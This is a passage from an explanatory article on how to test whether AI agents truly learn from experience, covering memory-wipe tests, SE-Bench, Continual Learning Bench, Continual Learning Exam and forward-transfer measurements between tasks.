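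- **Caches.** These hold saved results, such as the answer to an earlier search. They can also hold the internal numbers that a model computed while reading a text, which let it continue without reading the text again.

An agent's environment can also store the results of its experience. Cloos and colleagues restored the island every hour. Otherwise, an agent with no memory could have started from the towers it had built the day before. Similarly, an office assistant that has spent six months tidying a customer database will find the work easier even after its memory is wiped, because the database is still tidy.

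*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes deleting an agent's notes from switching off writing, which stops the agent adding to them, and from switching off reading, which leaves them in place but out of reach. Switching off reading also works for this test, and the tester can undo it. If the support assistant drops to 43 and then returns to 70 when reading is switched back on, the notes are very likely the cause. If it stays at 43, something else changed between the runs.

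Before wiping the store, it also helps to check whether the agent uses it. In the agent runs collected for *SkillCore* (2026), only 3.2% loaded a saved skill and then acted. An agent that seldom reads its store will lose little when the store is wiped, and a tester who hadn't looked at the logs might take this as evidence that the agent had internalized the contents.

Adapters are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues count a lasting adapter as part of the model's changed state, much as Hou and colleagues do. A tester who wants to know what the assistant can do without its notes should therefore leave the adapter attached. Removing it too restores the original weights and the original score. A second run without the adapter can still be useful if nobody outside the company knows whether anything else changed. Publishing both scores, as Tu in effect did, lets readers apply whichever definition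 they prefer.

Some designs are hard to classify even with this test. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) had a model learn from mathematics problems without being given the answers. For each problem, the model writes several solutions and treats the most common answer as correct. The system then uses that answer to train a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that goes in front of a question as if it were text. Each soft prompt is about 0.001% of the size of the model. The system adds it to a pool and retrieves the closest match when a similar problem arrives.

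A soft prompt is produced by training and unreadable to humans, like an adapter, but it sits in a pool until the system retrieves it and takes up room in the context, like a note. The underlying model never changes, so emptying the pool removes the whole improvement. The pool therefore counts as a store in a wipe test, but its contents aren't equivalent to written notes. The test can show where an improvement is stored without showing what kind of thing it is. In the same experiments, saved text from past solutions helped little with new problems, while the trained prompts helped a good deal.

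### A library with invented names

The cleanest version of the test uses knowledge the model can't already have. In *SE-BENCH*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a test from NumPy, a widely used Python library of mathematical functions. They renamed 268 of its functions with nonsense words and rewrote the documentation to match. For example, numpy.mean, which computes an average, became zwc.kocito. A solution counts only if it gives the right results, uses the renamed library and never imports the original.

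The tasks are easy in ordinary NumPy, since Yuan and colleagues kept only those that each of three strong models could solve with it. The 718 training tasks each need one function. Of the 699 test tasks, 259 need one function and 440 need several, although the system has not practised combining functions.

Without documentation or training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0%, even with 64 tries at each task. With the relevant documentation in its context and the same number of tries, it solved 85.3% of the single-function tasks and 70.5% of the others. The zero baseline makes the benchmark useful because a model that correctly writes zwc.kocito must have got the name from its training or its context. A rise in score from 40 to 43 would be harder to interpret, since it may not reflect any learning.

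Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of learning the library. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the model to reproduce correct solutions that it had written with the documentation available. Open-SFT kept the documentation in the context during this training, while Closed-SFT removed it. Closed-SFT-RL added reinforcement learning, again without documentation. ExpeL, a memory method, leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves two similar solved examples and one general insight from its store for each new task. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores when tested without documentation, averaged over five runs.

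| Method | Experience available during the test | Single-function tasks | Multi-function tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-SFT | Weights only | 0% | 0% |
| Closed-SFT | Weights only | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| Closed-SFT-RL | Weights only | 54.4% | 17.9% |
| ExpeL | Memory store | 47.1% | 15.5% |

The three trained models have no memory store, so their scores already measure performance without one. ExpeL's weights are unchanged from the original model, which scored 0%, so its score after a wipe is known without running the test.

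The low multi-function scores may reflect errors on individual functions rather than difficulty combining functions the models know. These tasks need at least three functions. If a model has a 54.4% chance of getting each one right, and the chances are independent, it will get three right about 16% of the time. Closed-SFT-RL scored 17.9%. The same rough calculation gives 6% for Closed-SFT and 10% for ExpeL, and both scored somewhat higher.

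### Training does not guarantee internalization

Open-SFT trained on the same solutions as Closed-SFT, and its weights changed, but it retained nothing it could use. Yuan and colleagues call this the open-book paradox. It probably happens because a model that can see the documentation during training can copy the name zwc.kocito, so the training never rewards it for remembering the name. If the documentation is removed during training, the model can reduce its errors only by storing the name in its weights.

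Closed-SFT still did better than Open-SFT when Yuan and colleagues gave both models the documentation during the test, which should have favoured Open-SFT. This suggests that Closed-SFT's advantage didn't come simply from having training prompts that looked like the test prompts.

Reinforcement learning alone also scored zero, with or without documentation. Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to two of its standard features. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word, and learning a nonsense name requires a large change. The other pushes the model away from answers that score below average, which may erase a name it has only half learned. Adding either feature to a training method that had scored 51.0% on single-function tasks reduced its score to zero.

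After Closed-SFT had taught the names, however, reinforcement learning raised the score by almost 15 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from better use of what the model had already learned. It made up nonexistent library features far less often, but it got function names wrong about as often as before. A higher score after a wipe can therefore come from better use of existing knowledge, without any new knowledge in the weights.

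Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training tasks for these experiments, whereas a deployed agent would have to find its own. When Qwen3-8B invented practice tasks from the documentation and then trained with the documentation removed, it scored 22.5% on single-function tasks and 8.7% on the others, about half to three-quarters of its scores with Claude's tasks.

The open-book result doesn't hold for everything a model might learn. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, trained models on simulated household and online shopping tasks with written guidance. One model with 4 billion parameters solved 39.4% of the household tasks before training. After training with the guidance always in view, it solved 76.3% with the guidance removed. Removing the guidance during training added between 3.8 and 8 points across all the experiments,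 which helps, but is much smaller than the difference between 0% and 39.6%. A model can probably learn to look inside cupboards by imitating successful attempts, but it can't work out the word "kocito" that way.

The models learned to mention the guidance because some of the solutions in their training data did, and they still cited it in 12% to 46% of test runs after it was removed. A tester who read "according to the task guidance" in an agent's reasoning might reasonably suspect that the wipe had failed, when the agent was only repeating a phrase from its training. Liu and colleagues eliminated most of these references, with no loss of success, by not training on sentences that mentioned the guidance.

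Some developers now build the wipe into training. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a full set of written skills in the context and regularly test the model with and without each group of them. They drop the groups that no longer help and lower the limit on skills until none remain. A model with 3 billion parameters then solved 87.9% of household tasks with no skills available. A similar method that never used written skills reached 78.2%, so the skills seem to have added roughly 10 points that remained after they were removed. SkillRL, a method that keeps its skills, scored 82.4%, although Lu and colleagues ran a reduced version of it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SKILL0 and SkillRL scored about the same. These models had internalized their skills when they were tested, but they might lose them after training on something else.

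### Notes can beat weights that pass

In the SE-Bench results for Qwen3-8B, ExpeL scored higher than Closed-SFT on both kinds of task (47.1% against 39.6%, and 15.5% against 11.6%), even though ExpeL fails the wipe test completely and Closed-SFT passes it. A firm choosing between the two would get more work done with ExpeL if it could rely on keeping its memory store.

The same was true of two smaller Qwen models, and the gap was even wider. With the 4-billion-parameter model, ExpeL scored 39.4% on single-function tasks and Closed-SFT scored 25.1%. But not every memory method did well. ACE scored only 11.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

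On two other models, Closed-SFT beat ExpeL. It scored 50.6% on single-function tasks with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 40.2% for ExpeL, and 42.2% against 14.8% with a small Llama model. Size can't fully explain the reversal, since the Llama model is smaller than two of the Qwen models on which ExpeL won. Some models may be better than others at using retrieved examples or absorbing new names. A firm would have to compare the two methods on the model it intends to use, and a wipe test alone would not show which to buy.

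## Do scores rise over repeated tasks because of experience?

A buyer could also give each assistant a few months of work and see whether its scores rise. Rising scores are encouraging, but they don't prove that the assistant learned anything, because scores also rise for reasons unrelated to experience. To measure what experience contributed, the buyer needs a stateless run of the same assistant on the same tasks.

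### What else can move the curve

Scores may rise because the tasks get easier. If a support assistant gets its easiest tickets in June, its scores will rise in June even if it retains nothing from earlier tickets.

Harder tasks can hide learning in the same way. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents work through series of five professional assignments, and they pass an assignment only if they get every item on its checklist right. The checklists average 19 items for the first assignment and 37 for the fifth. Suppose an agent gets each item right 98% of the time, with independent mistakes. It would pass 68% of first assignments (0.98¹⁹) but only 47% of fifth ones (0.98³⁷). If experience halved its error rate by the fifth assignment, it would pass 69% of fifth assignments (0.99³⁷). Its pass rate would barely change from first to fifth, even though it made half as many mistakes per item.

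Scores can also rise because of selection. An agent that fails an assignment in this benchmark doesn't get the next one in the series. When agents had one attempt at each assignment, the typical system passed 50% of the second assignments it reached and 75% of the fifth. But an agent reached a fifth assignment only in series where it had already passed four, and those series probably suited it. *Continual Learning Exam* attributes the rise to both selection and accumulated experience, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

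Retries and model upgrades can raise scores too, and a strong model may score well from the start without learning anything.

### Tasks with something to learn

Even an excellent learner would show no improvement on forty unrelated puzzles. Asawa and colleagues therefore built Continual Learning Bench from six sequences of tasks, 301 tasks in all, and the tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure. A model can't have learned this structure in training, but it can infer it from the early tasks and use it in later ones. Two or three experts checked whether each sequence was realistic and whether experience should help.

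- **Radio monitoring (90 scans).** The system reports which channels are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so it has to remember channels it can't currently see.
- **Bug fixing (19 bugs).** The bugs come from two Python codebases, and a system that knows its way around needs fewer steps.
- **Survival estimates (20 datasets).** Five studies of a fictional disease record patients in different ways, and each covers a skewed sample.
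- **Database questions (40 questions).** The system has to discover what obscure tables and columns contain.
- **Poker (120 hands).** Each opponent follows a fixed strategy with weaknesses to exploit.
- **Sales forecasts (12 years).** The system sees one furniture store's sales for one year at a time, but must forecast sales at three stores.

The database sequence also tests whether a system can stop relying on what it has learned, because the database changes after question 20. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, while the old column remains. The dates of musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and a new table replaces one that has lost some of its rows. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the system used, so an answer found with three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores zero.

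Some old queries will therefore still run but return the wrong number. A system that relies on its notes may answer question 25 quickly and score zero, whereas a system without notes would look at the columns first. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa, who created the benchmark with colleagues and the company, says that models struggled to revise their beliefs even when told that the database had changed.

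### Measuring the gain

For each task, Asawa and colleagues subtract the system's score in a stateless run from its score in a run with experience. A task that is hard for the system is hard in both runs, so the difference mostly reflects what the system carried over.

The six sequences use different scales, however. Poker scores are winnings, for example, and forecasting scores measure accuracy. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues calculate a normalized gain, which is the gain as a share of the improvement still available to the system:

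(average score with experience − average stateless score) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalized gain is

(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

Education researchers have used the same measure to compare physics courses whose students began with different levels of knowledge.

On the database questions, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 in the stateless run and 0.551 with experience, a normalized gain of about 44%.

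Experience can improve scores without making them rise steadily, so someone who looks only for an upward slope might miss the gain. When Sonnet 4.6 answered the database questions with its full history in the context, much of the benefit came from avoiding failures. Its score often fell to zero when it ran stateless, and held up better when it had the history.

The maximum score is sometimes impossible to reach. A perfect database score requires 40 correct answers without any queries, but even a system that knows every column needs a query to count the verified purchases. A normalized gain of 25% is therefore more than a quarter of the gain a real learner could achieve. Snorkel AI is working on human scores for some of the tasks, which should provide a better basis for comparison.

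### What Continual Learning Bench found

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, was among the simplest. Its average normalized gain was 25.4%, compared with 23.9% for the same model in Claude Code. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context, their baseline, beats dedicated memory systems.

Their results with GPT-5.4 support this for two of the three memory systems they tested. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context, 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, and 7.8% with a notepad that the model edits itself. But it gained 20.2% with Mem0, which cost about the same as plain context ($18 per run). Neither Mem0 (95% interval 14.3% to 26.1%) nor plain context (11.0% to 29.2%) is clearly better, and both intervals overlap with that of the leading Sonnet system.

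The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work. The table gives normalized gains calculated from the published totals.

| Sequence | Sonnet 4.6, plain context | GPT-5.4, plain context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 7% | 27% |
| Survival estimates | 7% | −2% | −3% |
| Database questions | 25% | 24% | 36% |
| Poker | 3% | −4% | −2% |
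| Sales forecasts | 71% | 57% | 42% |
| Average | 25.4% | 20.1% | 20.2% |

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did better on bugs and database questions, while plain context did better on radio monitoring and sales. This may be because a database question often depends on one fact, such as the name of a column, which Mem0 can look up, whereas a forecast depends on the whole record. Sales forecasts alone account for nearly half of the leading system's average, so a firm would learn more from the score on the task closest to its own work.

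Experience can also make a system worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) with a notepad and 317 without it.

In one series of sales forecasts, a system scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame, and predicted almost no growth for five years. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated the same product and predicted growth of about 16% a year. It responded to feedback but put too much weight on the latest score. In the survival sequence, by contrast, a system had seen useful evidence in earlier studies but decided it didn't apply, and gave the same estimates for 28 of the 36 groups of patients.

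### How uncertain the gains are

The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the variation among the runs with experience. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience, changing the order of the tasks where possible, but only once without experience.

Suppose both kinds of run vary by the same amount, with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of an average of five runs is s / √5, or about 0.45s. Once the single stateless run is included, the standard error of the gain is

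√(s² / 5 + s²) ≈ 1.10s

which would make the intervals almost two and a half times as wide. Stateless runs may vary less than this assumes, because an early mistake can't affect later tasks, but they still vary.

The published results suggest that chance variation in the stateless scores affects the measured gains. Subtracting each system's gain from its total score gives its stateless score. On the 19 bugs, the five systems running GPT-5.4 had stateless scores between 8.1 and 10.0, a spread of almost 2 points, while their gains ranged from −0.8 to 3.0. The systems use different harnesses, which may explain some of the spread. But Mem0 had the lowest stateless score of the five, which makes its gain on this sequence look larger. Repeating the stateless run as often as the stateful run would show how much of the gain was luck.

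### Reusing old lessons and adapting to new conditions

Two systems can have equal gains for different reasons. One may apply old lessons as soon as conditions change, while the other starts badly and recovers quickly. Asawa and colleagues therefore split normalized gain into two parts, which they call stability and plasticity. The first part, reuse, comes from the first task after each change, such as the first hand against a new poker opponent, when the system has only older experience to go on. The second part, adaptation, comes from the remaining tasks, when it has already had some feedback under the new conditions. For either part, the calculation is

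share of all tasks × average gain on those tasks / (maximum score − average stateless score)

and the two parts add up to the normalized gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad reused old lessons most, but the systems using plain context or Claude Code adapted most to new information. GPT-5.4 reused almost nothing with plain context or ACE, so its gains came mainly from repeated practice under the same conditions.

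A low figure for reuse is weak evidence that a system has forgotten its earlier lessons, because it is based on so few tasks. In a sequence of 40 tasks with one change halfway through, reuse can appear only on task 21. Task 1 also counts as a first task, but the system has no experience to reuse yet. Even perfect reuse would therefore add only about 2.5 percentage points (1 / 40). A tester mainly interested in reuse would need more changes, or several tasks without feedback after each change.

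### Newer models

The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI still lists only the original 12 systems, but its figures differ somewhat from those in the paper. The two leading Sonnet systems tie at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 scores 22.4% to plain context's 18.9%. The case for plain context is therefore weaker on the leaderboard than in the paper.

The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, although Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models learn.

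Asawa told Snorkel AI that Anthropic later used the benchmark when it released Fable, and that a system in which Fable managed its own memory beat versions running on Opus or Sonnet. According to his interviewer, Snorkel AI co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, Anthropic partly attributed the result to the way the system distilled general rules into its memory. But Fable's total score could also be higher because it is a stronger model, so we would need each model's stateless score to tell whether Fable learns better.

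### A long exam without a control

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", each a series of five assignments. In one ladder, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out what an upgrade would involve, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old version, prepares a security review and writes notices for customers. Each assignment after the first draws on earlier ones.

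Agents took the ladders in a fixed order with their weights frozen, and kept their notes and skills throughout. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two runs. In the first run, agents had one attempt per level and no feedback beyond pass or fail. In the second, agents that failed received feedback on which part of the checklist had gone wrong and could revise their work once.

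The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. It finished 28 ladders in the second run. The median improvement between the runs was 5.3 percentage points. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code improved the most, by 13.2 points, and one combination got worse.

These improvements aren't evidence of learning across tasks, because an agent could read the feedback, correct its spreadsheet and pass without remembering anything from an earlier ladder. A single correction can also raise the score by more than one level, because it lets the agent attempt the levels that follow. For example, an agent that used feedback to correct its first assignment might then complete four more without using feedback again.

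Measuring what agents carry between ladders requires comparing their results with a run that resets the harness before each ladder and keeps everything else the same. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this control but reports no results for it. Without them, nobody can tell how much the system's experience contributed to its score of 47.7%, though the score is still a good measure of how much difficult work the system can do.

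The control would still not measure learning within a ladder. To measure that, a tester could give the fourth assignment to a fresh agent and to one that had completed the first three, then compare the results. The benchmark already allows an agent to start at a later level with the necessary files from earlier ones. Both agents would have to take the same ladders, including those on which the experienced agent would otherwise have dropped out, so the tester would have to let that agent continue after a failure and supply the missing files.

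The choice of harness affects scores. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent completed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run, and OpenClaw completed 16.8%. Better notes may have contributed to this gap, but so may better handling of tools or long contexts.

### When agents save the wrong thing

An agent can have a memory store that works and still gain almost nothing from it. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles return later with new inputs, so the old answer no longer fits but the method still works. The penalty is one unit for a wrong answer or a request for a demonstration, and 16 for an unsolved puzzle, so useful notes should lower the penalty when a puzzle returns.

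Three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna saved at most 1.7 points with the notes they chose to keep. One of them, Hermes-Agent, loaded its skill files on 524 of 525 returns, so retrieval wasn't the problem, but the files contained general advice that made no difference to the cost. When told to keep one working program for each puzzle, the harnesses saved 17% to 62% of the cost that learning could have saved.

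This suggests that a flat curve can come from a poor choice of what to save rather than an inability to use saved experience. A tester who finds no gain could give the system a good note by hand before concluding that memory can't help.

Notes may also lead an agent to do less work on a problem. At its low effort setting, Hermes-Agent used its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with memory off. When it returned to a puzzle, it succeeded in 52% of the 46 attempts where it received notes naming that puzzle, compared with 81% of the other attempts. But the puzzles named in the notes may have been harder, so the lower success rate is weaker evidence of harm than the change in tool use.

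### A benchmark from a company that sells memory

Letta released FrontierMemory in October 2026 to measure how much agents improve with memory. That is the right thing to measure, but Letta has a commercial interest in the results because its harness, Letta Code, competes with Claude Code and other harnesses listed in Letta's *Towards Agents That Learn*.

A company can unintentionally design a benchmark that favours its own product, though this one isn't necessarily biased. Letta's *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents* describes an earlier Letta test that used memories from the company's own office manager, support and programming agents, stored partly in Letta's file system. The test ran each scenario with the original, often messy memory and with a tidier copy. Real, messy memories make the test more realistic, but other companies' agents might organize theirs differently.

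ClawBeat's *Five AI agent harnesses took the same memory test* (2026) points to large differences between harnesses on FrontierMemory. As with Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, these differences could come from parts of the harness other than memory. Testing each harness with and without its accumulated memory would better show how much the memory helped.

### Experience can help without changing the model

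Even a very large gain may come entirely from looking up facts. Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks that depended on information from earlier episodes, and an automated check confirmed that the agents couldn't succeed without it. The success rate was zero without memory and between 55% and 100% with it. Memory made the agents much more useful by supplying missing facts, but it didn't necessarily give them a new skill.

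When information had changed since the agent first saw it, systems that searched for notes with a similar meaning succeeded on 30% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model. Even when the correct value was retrieved, agents acted on it only 55% of the time. Systems that updated the old information when they saved the new version did better, succeeding on 70% to 100% of tasks. Mishra also found that the best memory method for each kind of work always gave more benefit per dollar than replaying the full history, by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9. Plain context may therefore be a good way to gain from experience on Continual Learning Bench but poor value elsewhere.

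We know where the experience was kept in these experiments because the researchers chose the memory system. We couldn't tell from the gain alone. If a firm's assistant scores 40 in a stateless run and 70 after six months of work, its gain is 30 whether it wrote notes, trained an adapter or did both. To find out which mattered, the firm would have to remove them one at a time, starting with a wipe test.

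Asawa expects systems that train their weights to eventually make larger gains than systems that only manage their context, but the leaderboard doesn't yet include any that train their weights.

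## Does experience help on related tasks never seen before?

Repeated tasks can't show whether an assistant has learned anything general, so a tester also has to set new tasks that the assistant can't solve with a saved answer. If, after its trouble with commas, the payroll assistant fixes files with faulty dates more often than a stateless copy does, it has carried something over from the earlier failure.

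Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on tasks a system has not yet practised. It can be negative, because a lesson from one task can mislead the system on another.

### Measuring forward transfer

The simplest measurement compares two copies of a system on a new task B. One copy has practised task A and the other has practised nothing:

forward transfer = score on B after practising A − score on B without practice

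If the experienced assistant fixes 60 of 100 unfamiliar payroll files and the stateless copy fixes 50, forward transfer is 10 percentage points.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, let both copies practise B before the test:

FWT(A→B) = Acc_B(∅→A→B) − Acc_B(∅→B)

Acc_B is the success rate on examples of B that the system hasn't seen, ∅ is an empty memory store, and the arrows show the order of practice. This version measures whether practising A first makes a system better or worse at learning B. The two versions can give different results, because a head start from A may disappear once the other copy has also practised B. The simpler version matters more to a buyer whose assistant gets each new kind of task only once.

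### Choosing tasks that share a principle

The new tasks should share a principle with the old ones but have different answers. For example, the tasks could be to repair payroll files with faulty commas, dates or character encoding. Each fault needs a different fix, but checking the file against the bank's specification helps with all of them. A tester can confirm that an old answer doesn't help with a new task by giving it to a stateless copy of the system and checking that the copy's score doesn't rise.

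Some tasks should also look familiar but need different treatment, such as a file full of commas that the bank rejects because an account has closed. Evaluators can use these tasks to identify a system that matches on wording, much as the beginners in the 1981 physics study grouped problems by whether they involved ramps.

One of the creators of Continual Learning Bench told Snorkel AI that a good test needs headroom, a shared structure that the system can discover, and feedback to learn from. By headroom he meant that a newer model shouldn't score better merely because it is more capable. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that the system should gather its experience during the test, instead of receiving a finished history as in many recall benchmarks. A failed software test or a user's correction is better evidence than an agent's own reflections, because the agent can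 save those reflections and later treat them as facts.

### Raw records and abstract lessons

Hu, Long and Wang tested an agent that ran on Qwen-Plus with fixed weights. The agent practised 200 examples of one task and then 200 of another, adding to the same memory store throughout. Before each attempt, a keyword search found the closest entry in the store and put it in the context.

The experiments used two simulated worlds. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a *clean* object somewhere. In BabyAI, a world of rooms on a grid, task A was to reach an object, pick one up or open a door, and task B was to find an object. Task B was harder in both worlds. Without any memory, the agent's success rate was 95% on task A and 54% on task B in ALFWorld, and 70% and 49% in BabyAI.

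One version of the agent saved raw records of every action and result in each attempt. The other had the model condense each attempt into about three abstract lessons, such as searching likely places before unlikely ones. The table gives success rates on task B. "Easy" tasks are those the agent had solved without memory, and "hard" tasks are those it had failed.

| World and type of entry | Practised B only | Practised A, then B | Forward transfer | Change on easy tasks | Change on hard tasks |
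|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, raw records | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 | +4.6 | −26.1 |
| ALFWorld, abstract lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 | +9.3 | +3.3 |
| BabyAI, raw records | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 | −2.0 | −12.7 |
| BabyAI, abstract lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 | +8.2 | +9.8 |

Raw records of one task made the agent worse at another, while abstract lessons made it better. In ALFWorld, raw records lowered performance by 26.1 points on the 46 hard test tasks and raised it by 4.6 points on the other 54, for an overall drop of 9.5 points. An agent that can already do a task will probably succeed whatever it reads first, but one that needs help is more likely to follow a misleading example.

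Hu, Long and Wang describe two tasks on which an agent with abstract lessons did better than one with raw records. The first task was to put a clean bowl in the fridge. The agent with raw records retrieved a record of putting a bowl away, found a bowl on the dining table, decided it was probably clean because the table was clean, and put it in the fridge unwashed. The agent with abstract lessons washed the bowl first. On the second task, the agent with raw records put a towel in the sink and took it out again without giving the command to clean it. The other agent retrieved a lesson that the cleaning command works only at a cleaning station, and succeeded.

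The order of the tasks also mattered. When the agent learned the harder task first, the two kinds of entry transferred about equally well to the easier one. A record of washing a bowl and putting it away still works when the task is only to put the bowl away, though it adds an unnecessary step.

These figures come from two runs with 100 test tasks each. If we treat every attempt as independent, each forward-transfer figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and only the ALFWorld loss is more than twice its standard error. The difference between the two kinds of entry is better supported. It is about 16 points in each world, with a standard error of 6 or 7. The real uncertainty could be larger, because every attempt within a run used the same store.

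### High transfer can go with a poor score

Part of the contrast in ALFWorld comes from the starting points, since both agents ended at almost the same level (71% and 72%). When the agent practised only task B, it scored 80.5% with raw records and 65.5% with abstract lessons, so the final level was a drop for raw records and a gain for abstract lessons. On these scores, a firm whose assistant does one kind of task would prefer raw records, and a firm whose assistant does both would have no reason to prefer either. BabyAI gives better evidence for abstract lessons, because the agent that used them also finished 9 points ahead.

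A second experiment shows the problem with starting points more clearly. Hu, Long and Wang kept the abstract lessons but changed how the agent stored and searched them. The agent saved the lessons from each attempt as one bundle, saved every lesson separately, or saved them separately and searched again after every four actions.

| World and method | Practised B only | Practised A, then B | Forward transfer |
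|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, bundled | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| ALFWorld, separate | 55.0% | 53.0% | −2.0 |
| ALFWorld, separate with repeated searches | 79.5% | 78.0% | −1.5 |
| BabyAI, bundled | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |
| BabyAI, separate | 32.0% | 47.0% | +15.0 |
| BabyAI, separate with repeated searches | 48.0% | 45.5% | −2.5 |

In ALFWorld, the agent that searched repeatedly had the best final score despite slightly negative transfer. In BabyAI, separate lessons produced the largest transfer of all, but the agent's final score was 47%, below the 49% it scored with no memory.

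Its low starting score of 32% seems to have come from a fault in retrieval. In every BabyAI task B, the agent has to find something, so its memory searches were nearly identical, and about 88% of them returned the same lesson first. The more varied lessons from task A could then raise the score considerably by offsetting this fault. Reports of forward transfer should therefore include the two scores used to calculate it, along with the score of an agent that has no memory.

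### Keeping a lesson where it belongs

A developer can prevent harmful transfer by using each lesson only on the kind of task that produced it. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* with an agent that repaired faulty programs. The programs came from nine families, each with its own kind of fault. The agent saved its advice as short written skills, and its weights stayed fixed.

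In eight runs, the agent began with programs that mishandled boundary conditions and saved a rule for repairing them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule raised its score on that family of tasks by 0.398. When the agent used the rule everywhere, its score on another family fell by 0.461, and its scores on three more families fell too. Its average score over the whole run was 0.713, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never saved anything. Restricting the rule to the first family raised the average to 0.816.

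The restriction works by preventing transfer between families. In a follow-up that compared the two policies after a single update, the average change on the other families was −0.047 when the agent used its new skill everywhere and exactly zero under the restriction. An agent restricted this way can improve on new examples of familiar faults without becoming better prepared for unfamiliar ones.

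The benefit of experience also depends on knowing which family a task belongs to. In 27 longer runs, the restricted agent averaged 0.848 when the researchers supplied the family and 0.810 when a trained classifier predicted it. Deliberately giving the agent the wrong skill reduced its final score to 0.686, below the 0.764 it achieved with only its original instructions. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored between 0.909 and 0.916 in every setup, so there was little room for memory to improve its score.

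### A test of new combinations

Xu, Dai and Zhang propose a more demanding benchmark, Compositional Generalization over Time. An agent works in some field for a fixed number of sessions and encounters each concept only separately. The tester then sets problems that combine two or more of those concepts.

Xu and colleagues would give this test to their four versions of one base model, each with and without its saved material. The versions use retrieved cases, retrieved rules, training or a combination. The tester would match them on examples, computing power, tokens read, response time and the amount of data stored.

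Without their notes, the two frozen versions should perform only as well as the original model, as in any wipe test. The informative comparison is between the version that reads written rules and the one trained on the same experience.

However, this design doesn't work when an agent can learn how things combine only by seeing them combined. The retailer, for example, has a house rule that sets the price when two discounts apply to one order. An agent that sees only orders with a single discount can't learn that rule, whether it keeps notes or trains its weights, so all four versions would fail unless the base model could guess it. Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learner sees some of the pairs, so a test of it should show the agent some pairs and hold back the rest. The original design suits fields where the way of combining things is common knowledge, as in SE-Bench, where a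 model that knows the functions already knows how to combine them into programs.

Matching the resources would also be hard, because how much training uses relative to notes depends on how many tasks follow, and an adapter and a text file are unlikely to take up the same space. It may be more practical to let resource use differ and publish each version's score at several resource limits.

Xu and colleagues haven't run the test, and nobody else appears to have published results from it. The robot-arm experiment is one of the closer comparisons of weights and retrieval. Tu planned in advance to compare a version that trained on everything with one that retrieved lessons, and the retrieval version did better by 23 points. But the arm always reached for a cube, so the experiment included no new combinations.

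*Cortex* (2026) provides tools for the half of the test in which the tester withholds the notes. Its testbed measures how much of a context's benefit remains after the context is removed. The contexts include an agent's past experience and unfamiliar programming interfaces. The testbed also checks whether the resulting change has spread too far. A correction about one interface should affect only work with that interface, while a change of persona should appear on any topic.

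### Reflections stored in weights

Xu and colleagues cite one direct comparison of the two kinds of storage, *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that weights help most on unseen types of question. But *ParamMem* reports no test on such questions, and its results on storage are more mixed than Xu and colleagues' description suggests.

The agent's weights stay fixed in these experiments. A second model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, has an adapter trained on several thousand problems, each paired with a list of likely mistakes. When the agent gets a new problem, the second model writes a list of mistakes to avoid, which the agent reads in its context. For questions that draw on several documents, the second model breaks the question into smaller parts. The second model therefore stores what it learned in its adapter weights and passes it to the agent as text.

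The table compares this arrangement with DoT-bank, which retrieves records of similar problems the agent has already solved. Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B and could also read their reflections on earlier attempts at the same problem.

| Test | Neither method | Retrieved records | Trained second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
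| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
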